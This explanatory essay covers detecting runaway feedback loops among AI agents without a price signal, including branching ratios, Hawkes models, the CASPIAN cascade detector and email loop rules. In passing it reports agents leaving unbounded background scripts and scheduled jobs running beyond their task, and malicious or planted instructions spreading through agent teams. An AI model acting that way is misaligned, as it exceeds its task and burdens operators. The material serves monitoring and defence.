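# Detecting runaway dynamics among AI agents where there is no price to watch

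## What a price does for those watching a market

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or calling other software, with little human input at each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome. An agent may observe something that another agent has just done, so two or more agents can begin to drive one another's actions even if nobody designed them to.

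Trading programs in financial markets have long reacted to one another in this way, and people notice when it goes wrong because a price collapses. Most of the work companies now give AI agents produces no comparable number. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, states that anomalies among interacting agents have neither lasted long nor caused catastrophic losses. But that record covers only the episodes somebody noticed, and such episodes are hard to notice without a price to watch.

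### Terms

A feedback loop exists when a system's output returns as part of its input. Hammond and colleagues (2025) add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the loop can damp or amplify the system's behaviour. A thermostat damps temperature changes by switching the heating off when the room is warm, while a group of agents that each answer every message they receive will amplify message traffic.

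The trigger is the outside event that starts an episode, as distinct from the feedback that keeps it going. In a cascade, one agent's action prompts others to act, and their actions prompt still others. Correlated behaviour can look much the same from outside, but many agents do the same thing because they share a model, a prompt or an input, without influencing one another. Cutting the links between the agents stops a cascade but not correlated behaviour.

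Both can do damage. Hammond and colleagues note that a market can become unstable simply because many programs with similar strategies read the same signal and sell together. They add that the problem could grow if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, a call for research proposals, lists destabilising dynamics and correlated failures as separate topics, and asks how destabilising dynamics could be monitored.

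In runaway dynamics, activity causes more activity, so it grows or persists without further outside cause. Growth and persistence pose different problems for anyone watching. If every message draws two replies, one message leads to 1,024 in the tenth round, and eventually a server fails or a person complains. An exchange in which every message draws exactly one reply can continue forever at the same low rate.

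Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, deliberately produced the gentle kind of runaway by telling two agents on the chat service Discord to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It averaged fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, and an alarm set to detect growth would never have gone off.

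Checking the agents one at a time does not solve this. Each of the two Discord agents was following its instructions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce from any single one.

### The price as an alarm

The case for using a price as an alarm is that it is one public number and updates at once, that a fall is itself a loss to someone, so people have a reason to watch, and that an exchange can tie a trading halt to the price.

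The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of what a price achieves in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, where he compares producers who follow prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. Suppose tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. Users of tin see a higher price and economise, and Hayek thought it very significant that they need not know which of these happened. This is a strength for allocating tin but a serious defect for detecting feedback, because the watcher wants to know the cause.

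The defect matters in practice because prices often jump for no visible outside reason. Joulin and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, matched unusually large price moves in 166 stocks over 149 days against a news feed. They counted 177,674 jumps, or seven to eight per stock per day, against roughly one news item per stock every three days. With a threshold twice as high, there was still one jump per stock every day and a half. Most news produced no jump. The feed could have missed news about whole sectors or the whole market, but Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, reports that the conclusion holds even if collective jumps are counted as news. He attributes most jumps within the day to the trading itself, which can cause brief shortages of willing buyers or sellers.

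The way volatility fades after a price jump gives some information about the jump's cause. Joulin and colleagues found that the extra volatility fades roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after a news jump, where *t* is the time since the jump, and roughly in proportion to 1/√*t* after a jump without news. By these formulas, the extra volatility at the hundredth minute is a hundredth of its first-minute level after a news jump, but a tenth after a jump without news. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) extends this to individual jumps, and its fitted curves largely reproduce the sorting by news feed despite a good deal of noise. But this method uses the price's history, including some from after the jump. The price level at the moment of alarm does not separate the two cases.

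A price updates as soon as trades take place, but by then the programs have already reacted to one another and sent their orders. The price that people are watching can also help drive a fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recalls that in the American mortgage crisis of 2008, falling asset prices forced banks to sell, and their sales pushed prices down further.

Perhaps the most useful of the four properties is that a fall in price hurts someone. The falling price is both the signal and the harm, so the asset's owners have every motive to watch it. This property protects less well against a rising price. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no channel for communicating with each other. Drivers bore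 the cost, and the sellers had no reason to raise an alarm.

Finally, a price makes it easy to define when trading should halt. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide for American investors, explains that a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops all trading for 15 minutes (unless it comes after 3:25 p.m.), and a fall of 20% stops it for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds. According to TD Ameritrade (2020), the market-wide halts stopped trading once in 1997 and then on four days in March 2020, when investors were reacting to the pandemic. They did not stop trading in the crash of 6 May 2010, to which trading programs contributed.

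Everyone watching a market sees the same price, so they can all tell quickly when something costly is happening, but the price is a poor guide to the cause. Any substitute has to be judged both on how well it provides this quick, shared warning and on how well it helps people find the cause. Some substitutes may be better than a price for finding the cause.

### The bill

One objection is that much agent activity does have a price. Agents work largely through APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program call another), and many providers charge per call or token. A runaway costs its owner money, so the owner could watch the bill.

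An API bill is a fixed tariff multiplied by the volume of use, so anyone who already knows the volume learns nothing new from the bill. A market price reflects other people's judgement, because every trade needs someone willing to take the other side, and the price moves when such people become scarce. An API provider with a fixed tariff accepts the ten-thousandth pointless call on the same terms as the first useful one, and the tariff doesn't change when a thousand other customers' agents start doing the same thing. Hammond and colleagues mention methods akin to congestion pricing as a way to limit how many agents interact. Such a tariff would respond to total demand and would be closer to a price in Hayek's sense.

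Billing data is also often late. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs usually take up to a day to appear, and sometimes longer. A halt triggered by these figures would come hours after a fast loop had caused damage.

Providers have begun to improve on this. Google's spend caps work from estimated gross costs, which are available much sooner than the final ones, and they block further billable use once the total reaches the limit, much as a trading halt stops trading. In the public preview that Google Cloud announced, each cap covers one project and one service for a fixed month. Because the cap acts on a running total, a loop that starts early in the month can use up the whole month's allowance before the cap stops it. A small loop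 never reaches the limit. At an assumed rate of $10 per million tokens, the nine-day conversation on Discord would have cost 60 cents.

### What there is to count instead

Without a price, a watcher falls back on counts, and these differ a good deal from one activity to the next.

The most obvious measures for **messaging** are the number of messages sent, the replies per thread, and the time between a message and its answer. On a public platform, even outsiders can collect them. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, tabulates posts, comments and upvotes by topic. Eighteen posts about cryptocurrency prices drew an average of 724 comments and about three upvotes each. These totals can't distinguish agents answering one another from hundreds of agents each answering the original post. In private channels, the platform holds the full count, while each operator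 (the organisation that runs a given agent and keeps its logs) sees only its own agents' side. A runaway here wastes computing time and buries the messages that people need. It also matters whether one counts messages or bytes. Shapira and colleagues disabled an email server with about ten messages because each carried an attachment of about 10 megabytes.

When agents generate content, the host of the documents can count files, words and edits. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, recounts an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. A word count would have caught that growth, but not the decline that Hammond and colleagues measured when they had the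 language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, while the number of articles stayed at 100.

Offers in a **negotiation** may well include a price, but usually only the two sides see it. They can count rounds and the time to agreement, and a marketplace that hosts many negotiations can compare them. The harm may be a deal that neither principal wanted, or no deal at all. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes deadlocks among agents with conflicting constraints that a moderator who only summarises cannot break. These deadlocks are another example of persistence, since offers continue at a steady rate and nothing grows.

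In procurement, the countable events are orders, cancellations and changes of supplier, and the buyer and each supplier hold their own part of the record. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and a large population of buying agents switches to it in unison. This is correlated behaviour. It becomes a feedback loop when the seller raises its price to cope with the surge, the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, and that seller raises its price in turn. The price is public and moves constantly, yet each seller sees only a surge of customers who then leave. The damage is also harder to undo than in messaging, since a supplier may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors.

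**API traffic** is the best measured of the five. A provider can log every request to its service, with the response time and any error, and a caller can log every request it makes. A runaway can overload the service for all its other customers. Monitoring has a gap when a call to one organisation's service sets off calls to another's. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that can see everything its own agents do but cannot observe the wider pattern. They propose shared monitoring across participants, which open environments do not yet have.

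### Three identical curves

Suppose a platform carrying messages for AI agents records 1,000 messages in one hour, then 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 in the next three. At least three different sequences of events could have produced these figures.

In one case, tickets for a popular concert have gone on sale, and as word spreads, more and more people ask their agents to enquire. Each message is sent for a different person who wants something.

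In another case, a supplier has published a confusing notice. Thousands of agents with the same model and instructions read it, and each sends the same query once. The curve rises because more of them check for notices in each successive hour.

Another possibility is that one agent sent a question to a group of agents that respond to whatever they receive. The first hour's messages are then already replies to replies, and each message draws two more an hour later. No person has asked for anything since the beginning.

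The platform's operator should act differently in each case. For the concert, it should add capacity, because a limit on messages would turn away real customers. The supplier should correct the notice, though the burst will end anyway once every agent has sent its query. When agents are answering one another, extra capacity only lets the loop grow, and someone has to cut the links between them. Real episodes can also mix the three, for instance when enquiries about the concert prompt the agents to start answering one another.

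Observers can mistakenly see a runaway loop even when only two agents are involved. Before their deliberate experiment, Shapira and colleagues had an accident in which a user prompted two agents to write more every few messages. The agents' owner mistook the exchange for an endless loop, panicked, and took one of them down. A record of what prompted each message could have shown the user's involvement, which a message count could not.

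## Measuring whether activity feeds on itself

The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further events that one event directly causes. A message count alone does not show it. The three cases have identical curves, but *n* is about 0 for the concert enquiries and the queries about the notice, and 2 for the agents that answer one another.

### From one event to a chain

Suppose an outside event causes *n* further events on average, and each of those causes *n* more. The second generation averages *n*² events and the third *n*³, so the whole chain, including the first event, averages 1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … events. Call this sum *S*. Multiplying it by *n* gives the same sum without the leading 1, so *nS* = *S* − 1, and *S* = 1/(1 − *n*). A chain averages 2 events at *n* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

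The same small change can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on *n*. If an operator rewords its agents' instructions and each message draws 10% more replies, an *n* of 0.5 becomes 0.55 and the average chain grows from 2 events to about 2.2. But an *n* of 0.9 becomes 0.99, and the average chain grows from 10 events to 100.

*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) shows that when outside events arrive at a steady rate, *n* is also the share of all events that earlier events caused. At *n* = 0.9, an average chain has 10 events, of which one came from outside and nine were caused by earlier events in the chain.

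Chain sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of direct effects per event follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent random events, about 41% of chains at *n* = 0.9 stop at the first event, and the standard deviation of chain size is 30. An operator would see mostly very short chains and occasionally one with a hundred events even if *n* stayed constant, so one long chain is weak evidence that a system has become unstable.

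When *n* is above 1, the sum has no finite value and activity can grow without limit. At *n* = 1.1, with one minute between generations, each minute brings 1.1 times as many events as the one before. Activity doubles in about 7 minutes (ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3), and after an hour a single event has led to about 300 events a minute. With one second between generations, activity doubles in about 7 seconds, and with one day, in about a week. An operator therefore needs both *n* and the time between generations to know how long it has to react. In practice *n* falls as activity grows, because agents and computing capacity run out, much as a computer worm runs out of machines to infect.

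Even at *n* = 1.1, under the same Poisson assumption, about 82% of chains die out by themselves, so a system can be unstable for some time before a chain takes off. At exactly *n* = 1, a chain never dies out by itself if each action triggers exactly one more, as in the exchange on Discord. If the number of actions triggered varies randomly, the chain eventually dies out, but the average chain size is infinite.

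### Adding time: the Hawkes process

So far nothing has been said about when the further events happen. The Hawkes process, a standard statistical model of events that trigger other events, adds this. According to Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, researchers first applied it to earthquakes, which relieve stress in one place but bring neighbouring regions closer to slipping. The expected rate of events at time *t* is

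λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *tᵢ*)

Here μ is the base rate of events arriving from outside, and the sum runs over all past events, at times *tᵢ*. Each past event adds an amount given by the kernel φ, which depends on how long ago the event happened and normally fades with time. The area under the kernel, ∫φ(τ)dτ, equals *n*, the average number of further events that one event directly causes.

In an example channel, outside causes produce 4 messages a minute. Each message immediately raises the rate by 0.3 a minute, and this increase decays exponentially, losing about 39% of its value every minute (a decay constant of 0.5). Each message therefore directly triggers 0.3/0.5 others on average, so *n* = 0.6. The average total rate is 4 plus 0.6 times itself, which gives 10 messages a minute. The average rate alone does not distinguish this channel from one where all 10 messages come from outside.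 The two differ in how messages cluster, because messages that trigger one another arrive in bunches.

### Counting the effects of each event

An operator can estimate *n* directly by recording what caused each event, counting the events that each one directly caused, and averaging those counts. A reply usually includes a reference to the message it answers. For software calls, a trace identifier that each call passes on to the calls it causes can provide the same information.

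Even this simple count comes out too low when traffic is rising, because the newest messages have not yet drawn their replies. In the third case of the previous section, the platform carried 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 messages in successive hours, all of them replies, so dividing replies by messages gives 1. Leaving out the last 8,000 messages gives the correct value of 2, because the first 7,000 have drawn 14,000 replies. The operator should count only events old enough to have had most of their effects, so the estimate always lags somewhat behind the traffic.

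An average over a whole platform can also hide a loop. If a million messages a day draw an average of 0.3 replies each, two agents stuck in an exchange at *n* = 1 make no visible difference to that average. The operator has to calculate *n* separately for each thread or group of agents.

Missing links make the count too low. An agent may act because another agent edited a shared document or bought the last item in stock, and nothing in the record connects the two actions. The link can also disappear when a call passes from one organisation to another. The count can also be too high, because a reply names the message it answers, but its sender might have written something similar anyway. If several earlier messages together prompted one new message, the operator has to divide the credit between them to avoid counting the new message several times.

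### Estimating the ratio from timing alone

When events have no identifiers, an analyst can fit a Hawkes process to their times and calculate *n* from the fitted kernel. Researchers who study markets have to work this way because price changes aren't labeled with their causes, and their results show how much the estimate of *n* depends on the assumptions.

Filimonov and Sornette studied a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index from 1998 to 2010. They counted as events 24.3 million changes in the midpoint between the highest price buyers offered and the lowest price sellers would accept. They fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, with a constant base rate in each window and a kernel that decays exponentially. By their estimate, outside information caused about 70% of price changes in 1998 and less than 30% from 2007 onwards, so *n* rose from about 0.3 to more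 than 0.7. They proposed using *n* to gauge how far a market is from a critical state, and compared this to safety monitoring at a nuclear plant.

Hardiman and colleagues examined the same contract up to 2011 and found that *n* had stayed close to 1. They used periods of two months instead of minutes, and a kernel that decays as a power of time, roughly 1/τ^1.15, where τ is the time since the event. A power law fades far more slowly than an exponential, so a price change can still cause others hours or days later, which a 30-minute window misses.

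They then tested whether this could explain the apparent rise. They generated artificial data in which *n* was always 1 but the fastest reactions became quicker over the years, as had happened in the real market. The earlier method, applied to these data, gave an *n* below 1 that rose steadily, much like the published trend. This happens because quicker reactions put more of the feedback inside the window, even though its total amount is the same. Under their simple power law, about a third of an event's effects come more than 30 minutes later if reactions begin after one second, compared with about a sixth if they begin after a hundredth of a second.

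Hardiman and colleagues agree that feedback increased on a scale of minutes. They reserved judgement on Filimonov and Sornette's claim that the estimates in 10-minute windows showed precursors of the crash of 6 May 2010. But the synthetic test is strong evidence against reading the trend as a rise in total feedback. An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake after switching to a faster model. Replies that used to arrive after the measurement window would now fall inside it, so the estimated *n* would rise even though each message still drew the same number of replies.

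Long windows have a different weakness, because the base rate rarely stays constant for two months. Markets are busiest near the opening and the close, and Hardiman and colleagues corrected for this daily pattern. They note that without the correction, slow changes in activity would be fitted as part of the kernel. But correcting for the usual daily pattern does not remove the effect of an unusual week, and any remaining change in the base rate can inflate *n*.

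This error can be large. In a Hawkes process with a constant base rate, the variance of the event count over long intervals is 1/(1 − *n*)² times its mean, so the ratio of variance to mean gives an estimate of *n*. Suppose people send messages independently, at an average of 100 an hour in quiet hours and 300 an hour in busy ones, and there are as many quiet hours as busy ones. No message causes another, so *n* is 0. The mean count is 200 an hour. The variance is 200 from ordinary randomness plus 10,000 from the difference between busy and quiet hours. The ratio is therefore 51, and the estimate of *n* is 0.86.

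Short windows therefore tend to miss slow feedback, and long ones can mistake a changing base rate for feedback. Filimonov and Sornette chose short windows because of this trade-off. A good fit does not show that the estimate is right, either. Their estimates of *n* had a standard deviation of only 0.6% on artificial data that followed their own model, and they judged the model an excellent fit to the real price changes, but Hardiman and colleagues got a very different estimate for the same market.

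AI agents would probably make the timing problem worse, since many run on schedules. A thousand agents that each check a database on the hour produce tight bunches of calls without influencing one another. Filimonov and Sornette also wanted at least 100 events in each window, which their market supplied in 10 minutes, but a small team of agents may need hours. An operator that has identifiers should use them to count, because it can check for missing links, for instance by tracing a sample of messages by hand. Timing is better for comparing similar periods, with the same model and the same daily schedule, than for deciding whether *n* is above or below 1.

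### Slower recovery near the threshold

It may be possible to notice the approach to *n* = 1 without calculating *n* at all. Suppose a small disturbance adds 100 messages to a channel. Each generation of replies is *n* times the size of the one before. At *n* = 0.5 the extra traffic is below one message after 7 generations, at 0.9 this takes 44 generations, and at 0.99 it takes 459. This lengthening recovery is called critical slowing down, and researchers use it as an early warning in many kinds of system. An operator could watch how long traffic takes to settle after ordinary small disturbances, or could cause some on purpose. (A slow change in the base rate can again look like slow recovery.)

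*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) applies the idea to a mathematical model of agent populations. Pairs of agents in the model do best when they take complementary roles, with one going ahead and the other deferring. Each agent's past actions build up into a lasting identity that other agents can partly see and that affects who takes which role next time. The loop gain, Λ, measures how strongly this process reinforces itself. Differences in role sustain themselves when Λ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. A disturbance takes a time of 1/(γ(1 − Λ)) to fade, where γ is the rate at which an identity would fade without feedback.

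The warning works only if the gain changes slowly compared with this recovery time. Say γ is 1 per hour and the gain has reached 0.9, so recovery takes about 10 hours. If the gain rises by 0.001 an hour, it hardly changes during one recovery, and the operator has 100 hours to notice that disturbances are lasting longer before the gain reaches 1. If it rises by 0.05 an hour, it reaches 1 in two hours, before the operator has observed one full recovery. Puelma Touzel measures this by multiplying the recovery time by the rate at which the gain changes. The product has to be far below 1, and it is 0.01 in the slow case and 0.5 in the fast one.

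Software often changes in a single step, which leaves no time to react. In the same model, pairing high-status agents with low-status ones instead of at random doubles the gain. A platform that made this change to its matching rule could raise its gain from 0.6 to 1.2 overnight. Tests of individual agents would not reveal the increase, because the agents themselves would not have changed.

Puelma Touzel proposes an alternative that needs no record over time. Below the threshold, the variance from random differences between agents grows in proportion to 1/(1 − Λ), as the size of a chain does. It is twice its no-feedback value at a gain of 0.5 and ten times that value at 0.9. A monitor can measure this variance by comparing many agents at one moment, and if there are several kinds of role, it can estimate a separate gain for each. In one simulated comparison, two populations each developed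 a single division of roles and then stopped changing for a time. All the remaining roles appeared at a gain of 13 in one population and 104 in the other. The rate of past changes could not distinguish the two during the lull, but the pattern of variation had distinguished them before the first division appeared.

This result comes from theory and simulation, without data from deployed agents. Using it requires knowing how large the differences would be without feedback and having access to the platform's records of agents' identities. Working backward from the measured variation is also sensitive to small errors. In the comparison above, a 7% difference in that variation corresponded to an eightfold difference in when the other roles would appear. The model describes agents settling into roles, so applying it to loops of messages or purchases relies on the mathematics being similar.

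### CASPIAN, a detector for teams of agents

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) built a system of the same name that tries to detect cascades while they happen, and tested it on teams of language-model agents. The system looks for attacks in which a malicious instruction or corrupted data enters at one agent and spreads to the rest.

After every turn, CASPIAN estimates how strongly each agent influences every other agent. It bases each estimate on whether one agent's activity helps predict what a second agent does, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tool use, and "execution", which covers signs such as response time and errors. It then combines the results into one table with a row and a column for each agent.

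It then calculates the two largest singular values of this table, which are roughly the strengths of the two strongest separate patterns of influence. Amplification is the sum of these two values divided by their sum on the previous turn, so a result above 1 means growth. Venkatesh and colleagues caution that a burst of harmless activity can also push amplification above 1, so they add the spectral gap, which measures how far the second value falls below the first. They say the gap stays wide during ordinary teamwork, even when activity rises, but narrows during a cascade because previously separate patterns of influence become coupled. An alert requires rising amplification, a narrowing gap and a rise in the largest value, followed by further checks on that turn or over several turns.

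None of this tests directly for a loop. Two agents that influence each other equally produce two equal singular values and a gap of zero, but so do two unconnected pairs in which influence runs only one way. The gap may also protect less well against harmless bursts than intended. CASPIAN rescales the table by each agent's total outgoing and incoming influence before calculating the singular values. If those totals come from the same table, the largest singular value is always almost exactly 1, however much traffic there is. Amplification then rises exactly when the gap narrows, so the second condition adds nothing to the first.

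The test set had 727 scenarios from two collections of attacks on agent teams, 558 with an attack and 169 without. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each scenario in four software frameworks for agent teams, which gave 2,908 recorded runs. They set the threshold so that 5% of the harmless runs, about 34 of 676, would count as attacks. At that setting CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks overall, ranging from 72% to 89% depending on the collection, the framework and the type of attack. In the AutoGen framework it detected 87%, compared with 71% for a language model that read the complete record afterwards and 65% for the best of three detectors based on the communication network. A similar comparison for the LLM Debate framework is harder to trust, because it puts CASPIAN at 84% while the paper's breakdown by attack type shows no rate above 76% for that framework.

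These figures come from scoring the whole run by the strongest evidence at any point in it. The live alerts, which use the separate conditions described above, caught 74% of attacks within five turns. Venkatesh and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the live alerts, so it is unclear how many false alarms an operator would have to accept to detect attacks that quickly.

The harmless runs matter most for telling a runaway from a legitimate surge, but nothing in the test resembled a surge such as thousands of people suddenly wanting concert tickets. The 69 harmless runs from one of the two collections were ordinary mathematics and programming tasks. The harmful runs were all deliberate attacks, so the test provides no evidence about two cooperative agents that keep answering each other. Correlated behaviour could also cause false alarms. If two agents in contact both react to the same notice,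 and one happens to react first, its message may help to predict the other's without having caused it.

CASPIAN is clearly better than a price at helping to find the cause. In three of the frameworks, it correctly identified the agent where a successful attack had started in 73% to 86% of cases. It added less than 1% to the running time for small and moderate teams, but in the worst case part of the calculation grows with the cube of the number of agents. It also needs records from inside the team. With messages alone, detection fell from 79% to 61%, and messages are often the most an outside observer could see.

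## Loops between two automatic correspondents

CASPIAN was not tested on two harmless programs that keep answering each other. Email administrators have dealt with these loops for decades, and most of their remedies don't require estimating who influences whom.

### A mail loop, message by message

Suppose Ben writes to a company's support desk, switches on his out-of-office reply and leaves for two weeks. The desk's software opens a ticket and acknowledges his message. Ben's mail program replies that he is away. The software treats this reply as a new enquiry, so it opens another ticket and sends another acknowledgement, which Ben's program answers again. If each program takes ten seconds to reply, they exchange 360 messages an hour and about 120,000 before Ben gets back. Each message causes exactly one more, so the branching ratio is 1 and the message rate stays constant.

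A loop can be worse than Ben's. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) uses the programmers' term "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for a fault in which one incoming message causes several outgoing ones, each of which sets off the same fault again. The document is a proposed Internet standard for programs that answer email, and three of its rules would have ended Ben's loop.

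### Signals to the other program

Besides the visible From line, an email carries a return address where mail servers report failed deliveries. An automatic reply may leave this address empty, and Moore forbids programs from answering a message that has no return address, because there would be nowhere to send the answer. If the support desk leaves the address empty when it acknowledges ticket 4101, Ben's program sends nothing and the exchange ends after two messages.

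This works only if Ben's program sends its notices to the return address, as Moore recommends. A program that replies to the From line instead will keep the loop going. Bernstein (1997) warns in *Tools in the war on mail loops* that some mail programs do not support the empty address and that some replace it with another.

Bernstein also explains why the empty address can permanently end a chain of automatic messages. In qmail, every automatic message ranks below the message that caused it. An ordinary message can lead to a notice with an empty return address. If qmail cannot deliver that notice, it sends a report to the local administrator, and the chain stops there. A forwarded message keeps its type but records one more step, which also lowers its rank. No program in qmail answers an ordinary message with a new ordinary message, so a chain cannot return to a higher rank. AI agents have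 no such ranking, because people use them to answer ordinary messages with new ordinary messages.

Moore's second rule uses the Auto-Submitted header, a line of technical information at the top of an email. Its value is "auto-replied" on an automatic answer and "auto-generated" on a message that a program sends unprompted, for instance on a schedule. Programs should not answer a message that has either value. To stop a loop, one side has to add the header and the other has to respect it. If Ben's program does both and the support desk does neither, the loop continues, because the desk ignores Ben's header and its own messages have none.

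### Remembering who has had a reply

Ben's program can end the loop without the desk's help if it keeps a list of the addresses it has answered. Moore recommends that an out-of-office program send the same notice to the same sender only once in several days, with a default of seven. Ben's program answers the acknowledgement of ticket 4101. When the acknowledgement of ticket 4102 arrives, the desk's address is already on the list, so the program sends nothing. The exchange ends after four messages, including Ben's original enquiry. It does not start again after the seven days because no message is waiting for an answer.

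The list fails if the desk uses a new sender address for every ticket. Its false positives do little harm, since at worst someone who writes twice in a week gets only one notice. The rule suits programs that always send the same notice, but an agent that orders supplies may have good reason to answer one supplier ten times in a day.

An agent in *Agents of Chaos* had no such list. Its instructions were to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly replied to emails it had already answered. The researchers first told it to work out its own way of keeping track, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. This stops repeated replies to the same email, but it would not have helped with Ben's support desk, because each of the desk's acknowledgements arrives as a new, unread email.

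### Counting the steps a message has taken

Mail servers also guard against a different fault, in which wrong settings make two servers pass the same message back and forth. Each server that handles a message adds a line beginning with "Received", so a server can count these lines and refuse a message that has too many. Axway, a software company, describes a mail product that sets a message aside when it has 100 such lines, and Cisco's email security device stops a loop at the same number. According to Bernstein, administrators typically set the mail server sendmail to refuse messages with more than 25.

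This count doesn't help Ben because it starts again with each automatic reply, which is a new message with a new header.

A server can apply its limit on its own, but the limit depends on other servers leaving the Received lines in place. Cisco names the removal of these lines as a common cause of runaway mail loops.

The limit also produces false positives. Bernstein notes that some legitimate messages have 20 or more Received lines, uncomfortably close to 25. Youngman (2007), in *More intelligent mail loop detection*, reported that his server rejected messages that had collected many lines while looping on someone else's server, even though they had since escaped the loop. He asked whether his server could instead check if it had already received the message.

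That check can also give false positives, because a message may legitimately pass the same site twice. Dave Crocker made this point in an exchange preserved in *Re: Loop control* (2001). He preferred to count only the Received lines that name the local system and to allow three or four. The person answering him allowed 12, because each step inside his system added another line. A limit that is safe in one system can therefore block normal mail in another.

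Even a correct limit on forwarding steps can stop a loop too late. In Bernstein's example, a user with three accounts wants every message to reach all three and sets each account to forward its mail to the other two. The number of copies doubles at every step. With a limit of 50 steps, someone who writes to one of the accounts receives 2⁵⁰ failure notices, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

In Bernstein's remedy, each forwarding program adds its own address to a header called Delivered-To. A program that finds its address already there refuses the message. If two of the three servers do this, the sender gets only a few failure notices. If only one does, the other two still loop, and with typical limits the sender gets a few hundred notices.

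Content delivery networks, which stand between websites and their visitors to make the sites faster, use almost the same method. A website may use several of these networks, and a mistake in the settings can make one forward a request to another that sends it back. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019) defines a header called CDN-Loop. Each network adds its name to this header before forwarding a request, and a network that finds its own name in an incoming request has found a loop. An older header, Via, could in theory be used to detect loops, but some servers switch off certain features when a request contains it.

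Ludin and colleagues explain that the method works only if every network along the way preserves the header, and that networks must not let their customers remove it, because a customer may have created the loop as an attack. Anyone can send a request with a false header, so a network that rejects requests based on it must make sure attackers can't use false headers to block real visitors.

### The relay on Discord

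The nearest equivalent of Ben's loop among AI agents is the Discord exchange in *Agents of Chaos*. The paper originally reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Its later web version reports that it lasted about one hour, on 8 February 2026, and no longer gives a token count. The project has been checking the paper against the agents' logs, according to *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*, so one hour is probably the more reliable figure.

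A researcher who owned neither agent set up the exchange between Ash and Flux, which both ran on the language model Kimi K2.5. The researcher first asked them how agents coordinate. Without being asked, they then designed a coordination protocol and turned it into a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. After about an hour, both agents shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

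If the agents used the same 60,000 tokens within the hour, they averaged 1,000 a minute. That is over 200 times the rate on the original figures, but it would still be hard to tell from ordinary work. Current models can read 60,000 tokens in a single request, so an agent summarising one long report may use as many in a minute or two. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the relay would also go off when an agent summarised the report.

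The corrected figure makes the relay much weaker evidence that agents can keep each other busy for days. The same researcher tried three other times to cause a loop, and two of those attempts also ended without anyone stepping in. In one, Ash had to check its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. In another, the two agents were comparing notes when Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation. Unlike an out-of-office program, a language model can sometimes recognise that a conversation has become pointless.

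The remaining attempt did leave processes running. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version for more files.

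These were deliberate tests, and people had started most of what the agents did during the study. *Agents of Chaos* also cites outside work by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges in seven frameworks for building teams of agents, and by Zhang and colleagues, who used planted instructions to cause endless loops of actions more than 80% of the time.

### Why matching identical messages fails

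An obvious way to detect a loop is to look for a repeated message. This works when one email circulates between servers, and Cisco shows administrators how to write a filter that catches such an email by its identification number. It fails for Ben because each reply has a new identification number and each acknowledgement has a new ticket number in its text. An administrator could have the filter ignore both numbers, since the rest of the text would match.

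A language model has no fixed reply text to match. It usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can word the same reply differently each time. Its input also changes, since the conversation it reads has grown by two messages since its last turn. An agent might write "I'll wait for your confirmation" in one turn and "Standing by until you confirm" in the next, which means the same but shares no words with the first.

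### Turn limits

The simplest alternative is to limit how many automatic replies an agent may send in one conversation without a person's approval. An operator can impose this limit on its own agents without anyone else's cooperation, and it works however the replies are worded.

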